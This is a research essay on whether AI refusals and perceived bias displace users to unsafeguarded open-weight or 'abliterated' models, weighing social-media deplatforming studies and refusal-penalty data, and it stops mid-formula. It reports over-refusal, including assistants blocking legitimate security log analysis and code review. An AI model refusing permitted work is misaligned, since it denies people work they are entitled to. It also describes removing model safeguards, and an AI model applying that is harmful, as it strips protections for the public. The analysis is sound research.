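# Do Refusals and Perceived Political Bias in AI Assistants Push Users Toward Models Without Safeguards?

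## The claim and the steps it depends on

Companies train AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to refuse requests for things like explosives or methamphetamine recipes, and this training also makes them refuse some harmless requests. Many users also think the assistants are politically biased. Critics argue that the refusals and the perceived bias drive people to models that anyone can download and run in private, including versions that hobbyists have altered so that they almost never refuse. In the critics' view, this defeats the purpose of refusing, because the risky requests continue where no company can see them. Their argument is about displacement, meaning a user's move to another model or platform because of a restriction on the first.

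Parts of the argument appeared within a year of ChatGPT's release. In July 2023, Thompson (2023) described in the New York Times a wave of chatbots without the big companies' controls, and quoted Eric Hartford, a developer of one of them, WizardLM-Uncensored, who said, "This is about ownership and control." That November, Mark Gimein argued for uncensored models in an Atlantic essay, "AI's Spicy-Mayo Problem", saying that a chatbot that avoids everything controversial has little value.

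In the summer of 2026, critics applied the claim to security. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyze the attacker's log with leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on their own machines. A week later, a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), reported fears that guardrails would send customers to Chinese rivals. In it, the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik warned of an "asymmetric disadvantage" in which safeguards hold back legitimate defenders while attackers use whatever they like.

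In his letter *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng concluded more broadly that openness makes the technology safer, though he accepted that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed directions to harm people. Hugging Face was more careful than its defenders, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

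In its strongest form, the claim is that a person with an ordinary purpose is refused a few times, stops trusting the assistant, and spends an afternoon setting up a model at home. Since the setup only has to be done once, the person then uses the home model for everything, including a request made on a bad day that the assistant would have declined and its provider might have noticed. The home model may also be worse than a permissive assistant. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism center, described altered models that respond enthusiastically to a bomb plan. In this version of the claim, mistaken refusals do the most damage because they drive away people who meant no harm.

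Much of the 2026 debate is about narrower problems, such as a US company losing a customer to Zhipu or a defender losing hours during an attack. These commercial and practical problems matter, but they don't show that refusals increase misuse.

### Refusals and the safeguards behind them

A refusal is a reply in which a model declines all or part of a request. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) distinguishes ethical refusals, which are based on policy, from technical refusals, which are based on ability. Declining to write an insult is an ethical refusal, while reporting no access to a live legal database is a technical one. Pasch expected that users might resent ethical refusals more, since these can sound like a judgment on their motives, but he also considered that users might see them as a sign of a responsible system.

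The difference between a refusal and a technical limit matters for displacement because removing a model's refusals does not give it new abilities. Someone who runs into a technical limit has reason to look for a more capable product, and the most capable ones are hosted and safeguarded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put the best downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

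Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless or legitimate. In the definition used by *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), the typical case is a request that looks unsafe but is benign. Training a model to be safer can make it refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with two versions given extra safety training, using benign prompts designed to catch exaggerated caution. The original model refused 1.6% of the prompts, while the safety-trained versions refused 41.2% and 36.4%. Because this was a stress test on a small model, it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT refuses its users' requests.

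Refusal training is only one layer of what providers do. Safeguards include everything that limits harmful use:

- training that shapes the model itself, by filtering dangerous material out of its data or rewarding it for declining;
- filters that check what the user sends and what the model produces;
- monitoring of use over time, along with account rules that let a provider check who its customers are and cut some of them off.

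Any of these can get in the way of legitimate users, who cannot always tell which one did. Anthropic's filters for Claude Fable 5 passed flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Fable 6 The Return of the King*, a LessWrong post, the company warned that some routine coding and debugging requests would also go to the older model while it worked on the false alarms. Some of the company's safeguards were at first invisible. Anthropic apologized for that in a statement that Willison (2026) reposted in June, and promised that users would see every fallback. A person who gets a weaker answer without knowing why may well be annoyed, and may leave without ever seeing a refusal.

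Political slant and refusal also overlap. Perceived slant is the political lean that readers see in a model's answers, and declining to answer can look like taking sides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that refusing certain requests is one way developers try to keep a model out of controversy. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that some of the most-used models were significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression. Some readers will attribute that to caution and others to bias, so a survey asking people why they left an assistant would have trouble separating the two.

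### Where a user can go

A frustrated user can switch to at least three kinds of alternative, which differ in which safeguards remain. People who complain of displacement tend to speak of "open models" as a single option.

| Destination | Training to refuse | Filters | Monitoring and account rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another safeguarded assistant | Yes, with different limits | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight model as released, on the user's own machine | Usually some | Only if the user keeps them | None |
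| Uncensored model, on the user's own machine | Mostly gone | Only if the user adds them | None |

A user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini has also been displaced, but still has a provider that maintains safeguards. If most people who leave switch to such providers, the safety concern largely disappears.

An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. It may still refuse requests. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), unmodified open-weight models complied with an average of 19.2% of unsafe prompts, and altered versions complied with substantially more. But the developer loses control over safeguards outside the model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can ship filters with the weights, but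 anyone running the model can switch them off, and that the developer generally cannot monitor use or enforce rules. The developer also cannot recall copies.

CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits but blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the safeguards of the US models in the comparison did. CAISI added that users can circumvent the safeguards of any open-weight model they host themselves.

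An uncensored model is an open-weight model that somebody has altered so that it rarely refuses. One common method, "abliteration", edits the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Users don't need the skill if they can download a model that someone else has altered, and Hugging Face already listed more than 6,000 abliterated models by May 2026, according to Michigan Public. The lack of incentive may be the bigger obstacle, since an ordinary user who wants help with a cover letter gains nothing from an uncensored model.

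An unsafeguarded alternative is a model or service on which few or no safeguards work, and uncensored models are the clearest example. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 as released and did not need an uncensored model. Their experience is therefore evidence of a move to an open-weight model, but it is not evidence about demand for uncensored ones.

### The five steps

For caution to defeat itself, all of the following have to happen:

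1. The user meets a refusal or sees bias.
2. The experience puts the user off.
3. The user leaves, instead of rephrasing or giving up.
4. The user picks an unsafeguarded alternative.
5. More harm follows than if the refusal or the bias had not occurred.

The share of users who switch to a model without safeguards shrinks at each step. Suppose half of all users meet a refusal, half of those dislike it, half of those leave, and half of those who leave choose a model without safeguards. Even at these generous rates, only about six users in a hundred would switch to one.

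**Meeting a refusal.** This step requires a count of refusals in real conversations, with harmful and harmless requests counted separately. Test sets can't supply that count because their refusal rates depend on which questions the testers chose. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four proprietary models in nine languages and found explicit refusals in 0 to 0.44% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 41.2% in the stress test above. A rate per question also differs from a rate per person. At one refusal per thousand questions, someone who asks ten a day would meet one about every three months. For slant, the equivalent measure is how often people notice a lean in answers to their own questions, which for many users may have nothing to do with politics.

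The claim assumes that refusals put users off. Researchers can test this by comparing how people rate a refusal and an answer to the same request, or how often they keep using the assistant after each. The fall in preference or continued use is called the refusal penalty. This step is the easiest to measure but also the easiest to read too much into, because preferring another reply takes no effort, while changing assistants takes some.

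**Leaving.** After a refusal, a person can stop, rephrase the request, switch to another safeguarded assistant, or switch to an unsafeguarded one. The provider's logs show rephrased requests, but if the user sends nothing more, they don't show whether the user
switched to a competitor or just took a break. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) measures whether people send another message after a refusal, and states that this captures drop-off within a conversation, not the loss of a customer. To detect switching, a study would have to follow the same people across services. It would also have to distinguish switching for one task from switching permanently, because the strong version of the claim requires users to move the rest of their requests too.

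Users can also try to get the restriction lifted, an option the argument tends to leave out. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access program after the July incident. This gave Hugging Face, which had switched away for one job, a reason to come back.

**Picking an unsafeguarded alternative.** Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used data from a site where people compare two models' replies side by side, and modeled how refusals affect both which model users choose and whether they make risky requests. But choosing between two replies on a screen is very different from installing a model at home, and nobody tracks use of the model once it is installed. A record of what people were refused and where they went afterward would settle the matter. Without one, researchers have surveys and download figures, and download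 figures don't show why people downloaded a model.

Ng gives the clearest single account of the sequence in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. He describes asking Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for a security review of his team's own software. One stopped early, and continuing with the other would have meant dropping to a less capable model. The team switched to two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and finished the review. So refusals can cause a switch, but this was a skilled team with a lawful purpose, and the outcome was safer software.

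**More harm.** Critics often assume that pushing users toward uncensored models increases harm. But if an assistant refuses to give someone bomb instructions and they get them from an uncensored model, the refusal has failed without making matters worse, because the assistant would otherwise have supplied the instructions itself. To show that refusals are counterproductive and not just ineffective, critics need evidence that switching adds harm, either because the user goes on to make other requests that the assistant would still have refused or because they escape monitoring that would have caught them. Critics must also weigh that added harm against the harm avoided when other people gave up after a refusal, which requires numbers from every earlier step.

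### Who moves

Comparing users who left with users who stayed is an obvious but misleading way to study displacement, because people sort themselves into the two groups. Suppose an assistant starts refusing requests for help with scam messages, and a month later the users who left for an uncensored model are producing ten times as many scams as those who stayed. Committed scammers had the most reason to leave, and they were already writing more scams than anyone else before the rule changed. The same tenfold gap could therefore appear even if the refusals changed nobody's behavior. Because of this self-selection, the difference between the groups reflects who the users already were as well as what the restriction did.

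The distortion can be large even when a study measures only whether people keep chatting. In Kireyev's data, users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to send another message after a refusal than after an answer. But the model mostly refused risky prompts, and people who send those tend to stop early whatever the reply. Once Kireyev adjusted for the content and riskiness of the prompts, the gap shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. He could make that adjustment because the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical requests, almost at random. A comparable study of displacement would need to follow similar people, some of whom got a refusal and some of whom by chance did not, and record which model they used next.

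## What happened when social platforms banned communities

Displacement is much easier to study on social media than among AI models, because posts are public and many people keep their usernames when they move. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits. In 2015 Reddit adopted a rule against harassment and began to ban whole subreddits that broke it. This is a form of deplatforming, the removal of a user, community or site from a platform. Sceptics of the bans worried that members would regroup somewhere with fewer rules and behave worse there, which is much the same worry that critics of refusals have now.

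A subreddit ban closes the forum but not its members' accounts. Members can then post in other subreddits, follow the forum to a new site, do both, or stop posting.

### Communities that moved to new sites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2021), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two forums that moved. r/The_Donald was a large forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who called themselves "involuntary celibates". Reddit banned r/Incels in November 2017, and a former core member set up incels.co in response. The moderators of r/The_Donald had prepared a backup site, thedonald.win, and most of the activity moved there in February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting. (The formal ban came four months later.)

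The researchers collected posts for 120 days on either side of each move. They fitted one trend line to the posts before the move and another to the posts after it, leaving out the chaotic two weeks on each side, and measured the jump between the lines. The levels below are derived from their estimates.

| Daily level, just before and just after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 215 → 137 | 225 → 10 |
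| Active users | 7,600 → 2,800 | 960 → 180 |
| Posts | 26,700 → 12,200 | 4,800 → 2,200 |
| Posts per active user | 3.5 → 4.6 | about 6 → about 13 |

Both forums lost more than half their posts and an even larger share of their active users. Posts per user rose, as the last row shows, mainly because casual members dropped out rather than because the ban fired up those who remained. The researchers found 8,651 usernames that appeared on both the old and new sites for r/The_Donald, and 286 for r/Incels. These users were already unusually active before the ban. On Reddit, the matched r/The_Donald users had averaged 127 posts each over the four months, against 37 for the forum as a whole. After moving, a typical matched user from r/The_Donald posted about 40% less than before, and one from r/Incels about 30% less.

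The most active 25% of the matched users cut their posting the most, to roughly a quarter of its earlier level, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs. Some of this change would happen between any two periods, since people who are posting unusually often tend to slow down afterwards. Still, these figures show little sign of a core of enraged members.

After the move, r/The_Donald users clearly became more hostile in their posts, and r/Incels users perhaps did a little. The researchers scored toxicity with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely a comment is to seem rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. The share of posts rated toxic rose by about 32% among matched r/The_Donald users. It rose by about 10% among matched r/Incels users, which is too little to distinguish from chance in such a small group. A separate count of angry, sexual and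 swear words rose significantly in both groups, by 8% for r/The_Donald and 10% for r/Incels.

After r/The_Donald moved to a new site, its total posts fell by 55%, but the toxic share of its posts about groups it saw as enemies, such as Democrats and communists, rose by 42%. If the toxic share rose as much in its other posts, the new site had roughly a third fewer toxic posts per day than the subreddit. Whether that left the world better off depends on what toxic posts lead to. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues say they can't tell whether halving a community's posts is desirable if each member becomes 10% more toxic.

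Other communities went to Voat, a copy of Reddit that had very few rules and closed in 2020. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* compared r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, with r/FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people. Both heavy and light users from the two forums generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit. The QAnon group was more resilient in that its members were more likely to rebuild their old social ties. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset from 25 Reddit interventions. It includes 991 r/FatPeopleHate members whose usernames turned up on Voat. They wrote about 112,000 comments in the subreddit in the three months before the ban and 39,000 in its Voat version in the three months after. For 533 members of r/GreatAwakening, the number fell from 57,000 to 16,000.

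Reddit's bans also affected the people already on Voat. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examined six of Voat's general forums, on subjects such as gaming, technology and funny pictures. Toxicity in these forums doubled over the years of the bans. In most months, fewer than 5% of the newcomers became central figures, but there were so many of them that they changed the tone anyway. Members of loosely organized communities tended to scatter into these general forums, while ideologically close-knit groups kept to their own. The researchers counted anyone who first posted after a ban as a newcomer, so some of these people had probably come to Voat for other reasons.

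*Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that how much people talk about migrating is a poor guide to how many do. In the 90 days after Reddit banned r/FatPeopleHate, activity in the matching Voat community went from 180 posts and comments to 46,750. Over the same period, talk about moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% of what people wrote to 0.6%. In the QAnon community, discussion of bans and censorship grew somewhat, but talk of moving showed no clear increase. Ahmed also tested an automated search for statements about migration against 609 hand-checked records. Only about a fifth of what the search flagged was about migrating, and it missed most of the statements that were. Counting angry posts about refusals would be a similarly unreliable way to estimate how many users have left an AI assistant.

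### Members who stayed on Reddit

In June 2020 Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits at once, including r/The_Donald and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) studied 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular, comparing their comments elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. In the seven months after it, 15.6% of these members didn't comment on Reddit at all. Those who stayed became 6.6% less toxic on average. In 14 of the 15 subreddits, the members who left had been more toxic before the ban than those who stayed.

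These figures had no control group. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, added a comparison group of about 17,000 users of large subreddits that Reddit had not banned, such as r/AskReddit and r/politics. Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group, which removes trends common to both. Only about 2% of the comparison users stopped commenting, so the ban probably explains most of the departures. With this comparison, the estimated drop in toxicity shrank to 4.1%.

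The control group matters even more for the amount of activity. Affected users wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but comparison users wrote 28% fewer, which suggests that the ban's effect was much smaller than 32%. Many people selected for being active in one period can be expected to be less active in the next.

Cima and colleagues assume that many of the users who left Reddit went to other platforms, but they did not trace them. Some may have opened a new Reddit account or found something else to do. This is a serious gap in the evidence on displacement, because the share that left Reddit, 15.6%, is only a rough upper limit on the share that moved somewhere worse.

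About 5% of the users who stayed became much more toxic, with increases of more than 70% of the average level before the ban. This pattern held among people with steady activity, and toxicity scores spread out more among the affected users than in the comparison group. Both findings suggest that the increases were not just the few extreme changes expected in any large group, particularly when people write fewer comments and their averages become less reliable. Most of the users who became much more toxic were no more active than before and drew no extra engagement from others, so their influence was limited.

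In *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022) studied 1,478 members of three banned communities who kept posting on Reddit while also posting on their community's new site. The communities were r/The_Donald, r/Incels and r/GenderCritical, a forum hostile to transgender women. The researchers matched each person with someone who had behaved similarly before the ban but afterwards posted only on Reddit. Toxicity rose 23% more among people using both sites than among their counterparts for r/The_Donald, 41% more for r/GenderCritical and 20% more for r/Incels. The gap widened over time and was larger for people who wrote more on the new site.

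That last detail supports the idea that the new sites changed people but doesn't prove it. A person who was already getting angrier might both join thedonald.win and write ruder comments on Reddit, and matching on earlier behavior can't rule this out. The findings also appear to conflict with the 2020 results, because toxicity rose in both of Russo's groups, while Cima and colleagues found a slight fall. The two teams used different scoring tools and studied different communities. Russo and colleagues also chose Reddit-only users who resembled people who joined a fringe site, so these users were probably not typical members. A ban could easily calm most members a little while making those most attached to the community more toxic.

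Bans may also have led a few people to seek help. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) examined r/exredpill, a support forum for people leaving misogynist communities. After Reddit banned one such community, r/MGTOW, activity in the support forum stayed above its earlier level. The authors conclude that bans prompt some members to seek help, but neither ban they studied was followed by a statistically significant change in the number of people arriving from the banned forums.

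### Influencers and their audiences

*Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) examined 165 bans of 101 influencers, such as the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones. The researchers measured attention using Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which capture interest in a person wherever that person now posts. They compared banned influencers with those who would be banned later. Twelve months after a ban, searches were down 63% and page views were down 43%.

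Bans may reduce attention by more than that, because a ban usually follows a scandal, and the scandal itself draws some of the attention an influencer gets after the ban. Temporary bans also reduced attention, which suggests that influencers can lose part of their audience after even a limited interruption.

The audience may also turn to somebody similar. *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that after Twitter removed accounts on the political right, tweets from related right-wing influencers and commentators made up a larger share of the content and spread further. Among the commentators, virality rose by 88%. Other events in that turbulent period may have contributed, but the figures show why attention to a banned person can fall without a fall in demand for what that person was saying.

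*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) examines how ordinary users behaved after a mass ban. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Twitter suspended Trump and about 70,000 associated accounts. The researchers had surveyed Twitter users about their politics a few weeks earlier and could follow 1,778 of their accounts. Judged by the news sites they linked to, these users became more extreme immediately after the suspensions, returned to their earlier level within a few weeks, and then continued to moderate. Similar accounts on Reddit did not show this pattern.

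The data showed little sign of a move to fringe sites. Before the ban, 16 accounts had linked to Gab, BitChute or Parler, and 23 did so afterwards. This is a weak test, since a person can use Gab every day without linking to it from Twitter. By April 2022, conservatives were less likely than others to still be active on Twitter, which is more relevant to complaints about biased AI. Many conservatives thought the company was against them, and some may have left for that reason, but the data don't show why they stopped using Twitter or where they went.

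### Parler

The clearest case of displacement is Parler, a fringe social network popular with conspiracy theorists and the far right. Amazon stopped hosting it on January 11, 2021, and it stayed offline until February 25. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) studied the shutdown with data from people who had let the research company Nielsen track their computers or phones. This data was much better than that of the Reddit studies because it captured reading as well as posting and covered ten other fringe sites instead of one.

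The researchers compared 344 Parler users with 652 similar people who used other fringe sites. The shutdown raised the Parler users' chance of visiting another fringe site on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. This offset the lost visits to Parler, so the Parler users' total activity on fringe sites did not fall significantly.

Moving was easy because Gab, Rumble and Telegram were already running, many Parler users presumably knew them, and interest in politics was at a peak. Parler users also lost nothing in reach or respectability, because Gab was no more obscure than Parler, whereas a person thrown off Reddit has to accept a much smaller audience. The studies of r/The_Donald and r/Incels tracked only one new site for each community, so they would have missed anyone who went to Telegram. The Parler result is therefore a reason to treat the large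 declines in those studies with some caution.

Most of the evidence suggests that communities shrank and recruited fewer people after they were banned from mainstream platforms, and that banned influencers lost attention. The evidence that the remaining members became more extreme is more mixed. It is fairly strong for r/The_Donald and weak for r/Incels. After the 2020 ban, only about one in twenty of those who stayed on Reddit became more extreme.

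### How far the comparison with AI refusals holds

A refusal differs from a ban in several respects, so these studies may not predict how users respond to refusals. A critic of refusals could cite the hardened minority to argue that overcautious assistants will create one too, and a defender could cite the shrinking communities to argue that most refused users will give up, but both arguments depend on refusals and bans having similar effects.

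A ban removes a person or a whole group, while a refusal blocks one request. When Reddit closed r/Incels, its members lost the forum, its archive and their acquaintances on the same day, so they had little to lose by going to incels.co. Someone who is refused an answer about lock-picking still has an assistant that will help with the next spreadsheet. Users should therefore be much less likely to leave entirely after a refusal than after a ban. Unlike a ban, though, refusals recur, and no study of a single ban can show how the tenth refusal in a month affects a user's patience.

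Reddit moderators also remove individual posts, which is closer to a refusal than banning a community because the author is free to write another. Cerulli and colleagues included two such cases from June 2022. About 20% of the regular users in their data were gone from r/Ask_Reddit in the following three months, and about 25% from r/science. Some of these users may have left for reasons other than moderation. The researchers had selected people who had posted at least ten times in the three months before, and they had no comparison group. The 2020 study showed that a good part of such a decline can happen without any moderation.

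Another near match is Parler, which returned with stricter rules about content. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that existing users became less toxic after the return, but notes that some users may have left for Gab, Rumble or Telegram. If so, toxicity on the site could have fallen partly because its angriest members had left. These two examples fit the expectation that limits on content drive away fewer people than bans do, but they are too weak to establish it.

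If refused users mostly keep their assistant, they are more likely to use a second model alongside it than to switch. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) shows why this difference matters. The study looked at users of Gettr, a conservative alternative to Twitter, and compared those whom Twitter had banned with similar users who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups differed mainly in how active they were on Gettr and how long they stayed. The banned users had come to depend entirely on fringe sites, while the others could move between Gettr and Twitter.

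A refused user is in the second position, and can use ChatGPT for work and an uncensored model for whatever ChatGPT declines. That weakens the strong version of the displacement claim, in which the user moves everything. But the provider would still lose sight of the requests it had reason to monitor.

Another difference is that a forum's value depends on its other members, so it falls when they scatter. This is probably a large part of why banned communities shrank. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the drop in activity to the loss of Reddit's ability to put a forum in front of new readers. A language model works as well for one user as for a million, so home use of open-weight models should not be expected to decline as incels.co did. Predictions about AI based on the social media studies are therefore too optimistic, and they probably underestimate how long a displaced user would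 stay away.

But the group also organized much of the move. r/The_Donald's moderators built the new site, advertised it at the top of the subreddit for as long as they could, and let people reserve their old usernames. Members of r/Incels organized their move through chat channels. A user refused by an assistant gets no such invitation and has to find, choose and install a model alone. Refused users should therefore be less likely to move than members of banned communities, but more likely to stay once they have moved.

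The most important difference between harmful speech and misuse of AI is how each causes harm. Hateful or misleading speech does more harm when it reaches more people, so a ban that halves the audience probably prevents a good deal of harm, even if the remaining half is angrier. The harm from misusing an AI model depends more on what one person becomes able to do. Imagine that an assistant refuses to help a thousand people plan a poisoning, that 995 of them drop the idea and that five find an uncensored model. By the standards of the Reddit studies, this 99.5% reduction would be a great success. But if the 995 were curious teenagers and crime writers and the five were serious, the refusals would have prevented almost no harm.

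The Reddit evidence gives some reason to fear that sort of split, since the people who left after the 2020 ban had been the more toxic ones. There is another hint in Cerulli and colleagues' data on banned communities, which included r/DarkNetMarkets, about illegal online marketplaces, and r/GunsForSale. After Reddit closed these two, their members' comments on the rest of Reddit fell by about 85%, much more than for any of the political forums. Perhaps people who come to a site to get something done have less reason to stay once they can't, or perhaps they had used separate accounts for this and abandoned them. Nobody knows how many found another place to trade.

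Reddit users who moved to Voat after a ban lost readers but could still post the same insults, whereas a person who leaves the best hosted assistant for an open-weight model gives up some capability. A refusal can therefore stop even somebody who is willing to move if their harmful project needs the strongest model available, but not if an older model is good enough, as is likely for scam messages or crude instructions. The number of people who move is a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows what they wanted to do.

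It is less clear whether displaced AI users would become more hostile, as some forum members did. If the members of thedonald.win changed because they spent their days among hostile people, a private model should have a smaller effect, since its users are not in a crowd. The growing gap that Russo and colleagues found among people who wrote more on the new sites fits this explanation. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also link the rise in toxicity to the absence of Reddit's rules, and an uncensored model lacks rules too. A user whose requests are never refused might drift toward worse ones even when alone. The forum studies can't separate these explanations, because the new sites had both hostile crowds and lax rules. Users of a private model also can't make an existing community worse, as displaced Reddit users did to Voat's gaming forum.

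Parler was itself the permissive option, so the closest equivalent to its shutdown in AI would be a hosting company taking down a popular uncensored model, whose users then download a similar one elsewhere. The Parler result is discouraging for that kind of measure. A refusal by Claude or Gemini is more like a rule on Reddit. Substitutes exist, but a user who objects to the refusal has to give up a good mainstream product for something smaller and less convenient.

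## What users do after a refusal

People who see a refusal next to an answer rarely choose the refusal. Pasch measured this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, and picks the better one or declares a tie. He kept the 49,938 comparisons in which the visitor sent a single prompt, so each vote was about one pair of replies.

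Pasch searched almost 100,000 replies for phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", and labeled 3,500 replies from the resulting pairs by hand. He distinguished refusals from disclaimers, in which the model raises a problem but still attempts the task, for example by warning against gambling and then supplying the betting formula. He counted a refusal as ethical if it gave both ethical and technical reasons. He then trained RoBERTa, a small language model suited to classifying text, on these labels and ran it on the whole dataset. It agreed with his labels on 88% of the replies he had kept out of the training. Its mistakes probably blur the categories a little, so the real differences may be somewhat larger than those in the table.

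| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Some models refuse more than others and also differ in overall quality, so Pasch repeated the comparison while holding constant which models were competing and how long their replies were. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. Users may resent the moralizing in ethical refusals, as Pasch suggests, but technical refusals also have an advantage unrelated to tone. If a user asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, the model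 that declines may be competing against one that made up a number.

Ethical refusals lost only about half their contests and tied in many others, and a good share of those ties were presumably between two refusals.

Pasch then ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags text about subjects such as violence, hate and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of their contests and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. Users were therefore a little more forgiving when the prompt was flagged, but they still voted against those refusals about four times as often as for them. Pasch also breaks the results down by subject, but sexual and violent prompts have identical win, loss and tie rates, as do the two categories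 of illicit request. This looks like a copying error, so the breakdown is best ignored.

In these counts, ethical refusals of unflagged prompts made up 1.9% of all replies, which gives a rough idea of how often people encounter over-refusals. The figure for ordinary use could be quite different, because the moderation tool misses some harmful requests and flags some innocent ones, and Arena visitors like to test limits.

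The wording of a refusal made some difference. Longer ethical refusals, which tend to include an explanation or an alternative, won more often, as did refusals that engaged with the subject of the prompt. Experiments have had similar results. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and Hu (2025) found that a partial answer causes far less annoyance than a flat refusal.

Votes like these, which Kireyev and Vitorino also used, take one click, and the other model's answer is already on the screen. Someone using ChatGPT at home sees one reply and has to decide whether to continue.

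### A natural experiment in the chat logs

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a refusal would be for a company to refuse a random half of borderline requests, answer the rest, and compare how many users carried on in each group. But the company would have to answer requests it considers harmful, and outsiders couldn't run the experiment.

Kireyev instead relies on the models' inconsistency. Language models generate text partly at random, so if two users send almost the same prompt and only one gets a refusal, chance has assigned the refusal, as a coin flip would in an experiment.

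A model's reply to the same prompt can change from one try to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models 20 times each, changing the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different kinds of reply across the 20 runs, such as a refusal in one and a partial answer in another. With the temperature fixed at 1.0, the setting for nearly all the WildChat conversations that Kireyev used, the range was still 13% to 24% across five runs. A small part of this variation comes from errors by the model that labeled the replies.

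Refusals are inconsistent mainly for borderline requests. In Larsen's breakdown by subject, they were inconsistent for 89% of requests about copyrighted material but for none of the 15 about self-harm. Kireyev's method works best where a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, and can show little where it always refuses. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, refused 68% of its risky prompts, many of them so predictably that he could not get a precise estimate. The evidence below is therefore mostly about borderline requests, and much less about clearly dangerous ones such as those for bomb recipes.

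Kireyev drew about 354,000 English conversations with 15 models from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demonstration site where people tried different models in 2023. WildChat comes from a free chatbot that gave people access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes LMSYS as mostly people testing models and WildChat as closer to everyday needs.

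He restricted the analysis to prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored as having at least a trace of risk. This threshold was low enough to include an exam question about a damaged facial nerve. Another language model then classified whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal.

Two quantities describe each conversation. T is 1 if the first reply was a refusal and 0 if it wasn't. Y is 1 if the user then sent another message in the same conversation and 0 if not. Every user also has two possible behaviors, only one of which ever happens: Y(1) is what the user would do after a refusal, and Y(0) is what the same user would do after an answer. Kireyev estimates

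E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1],

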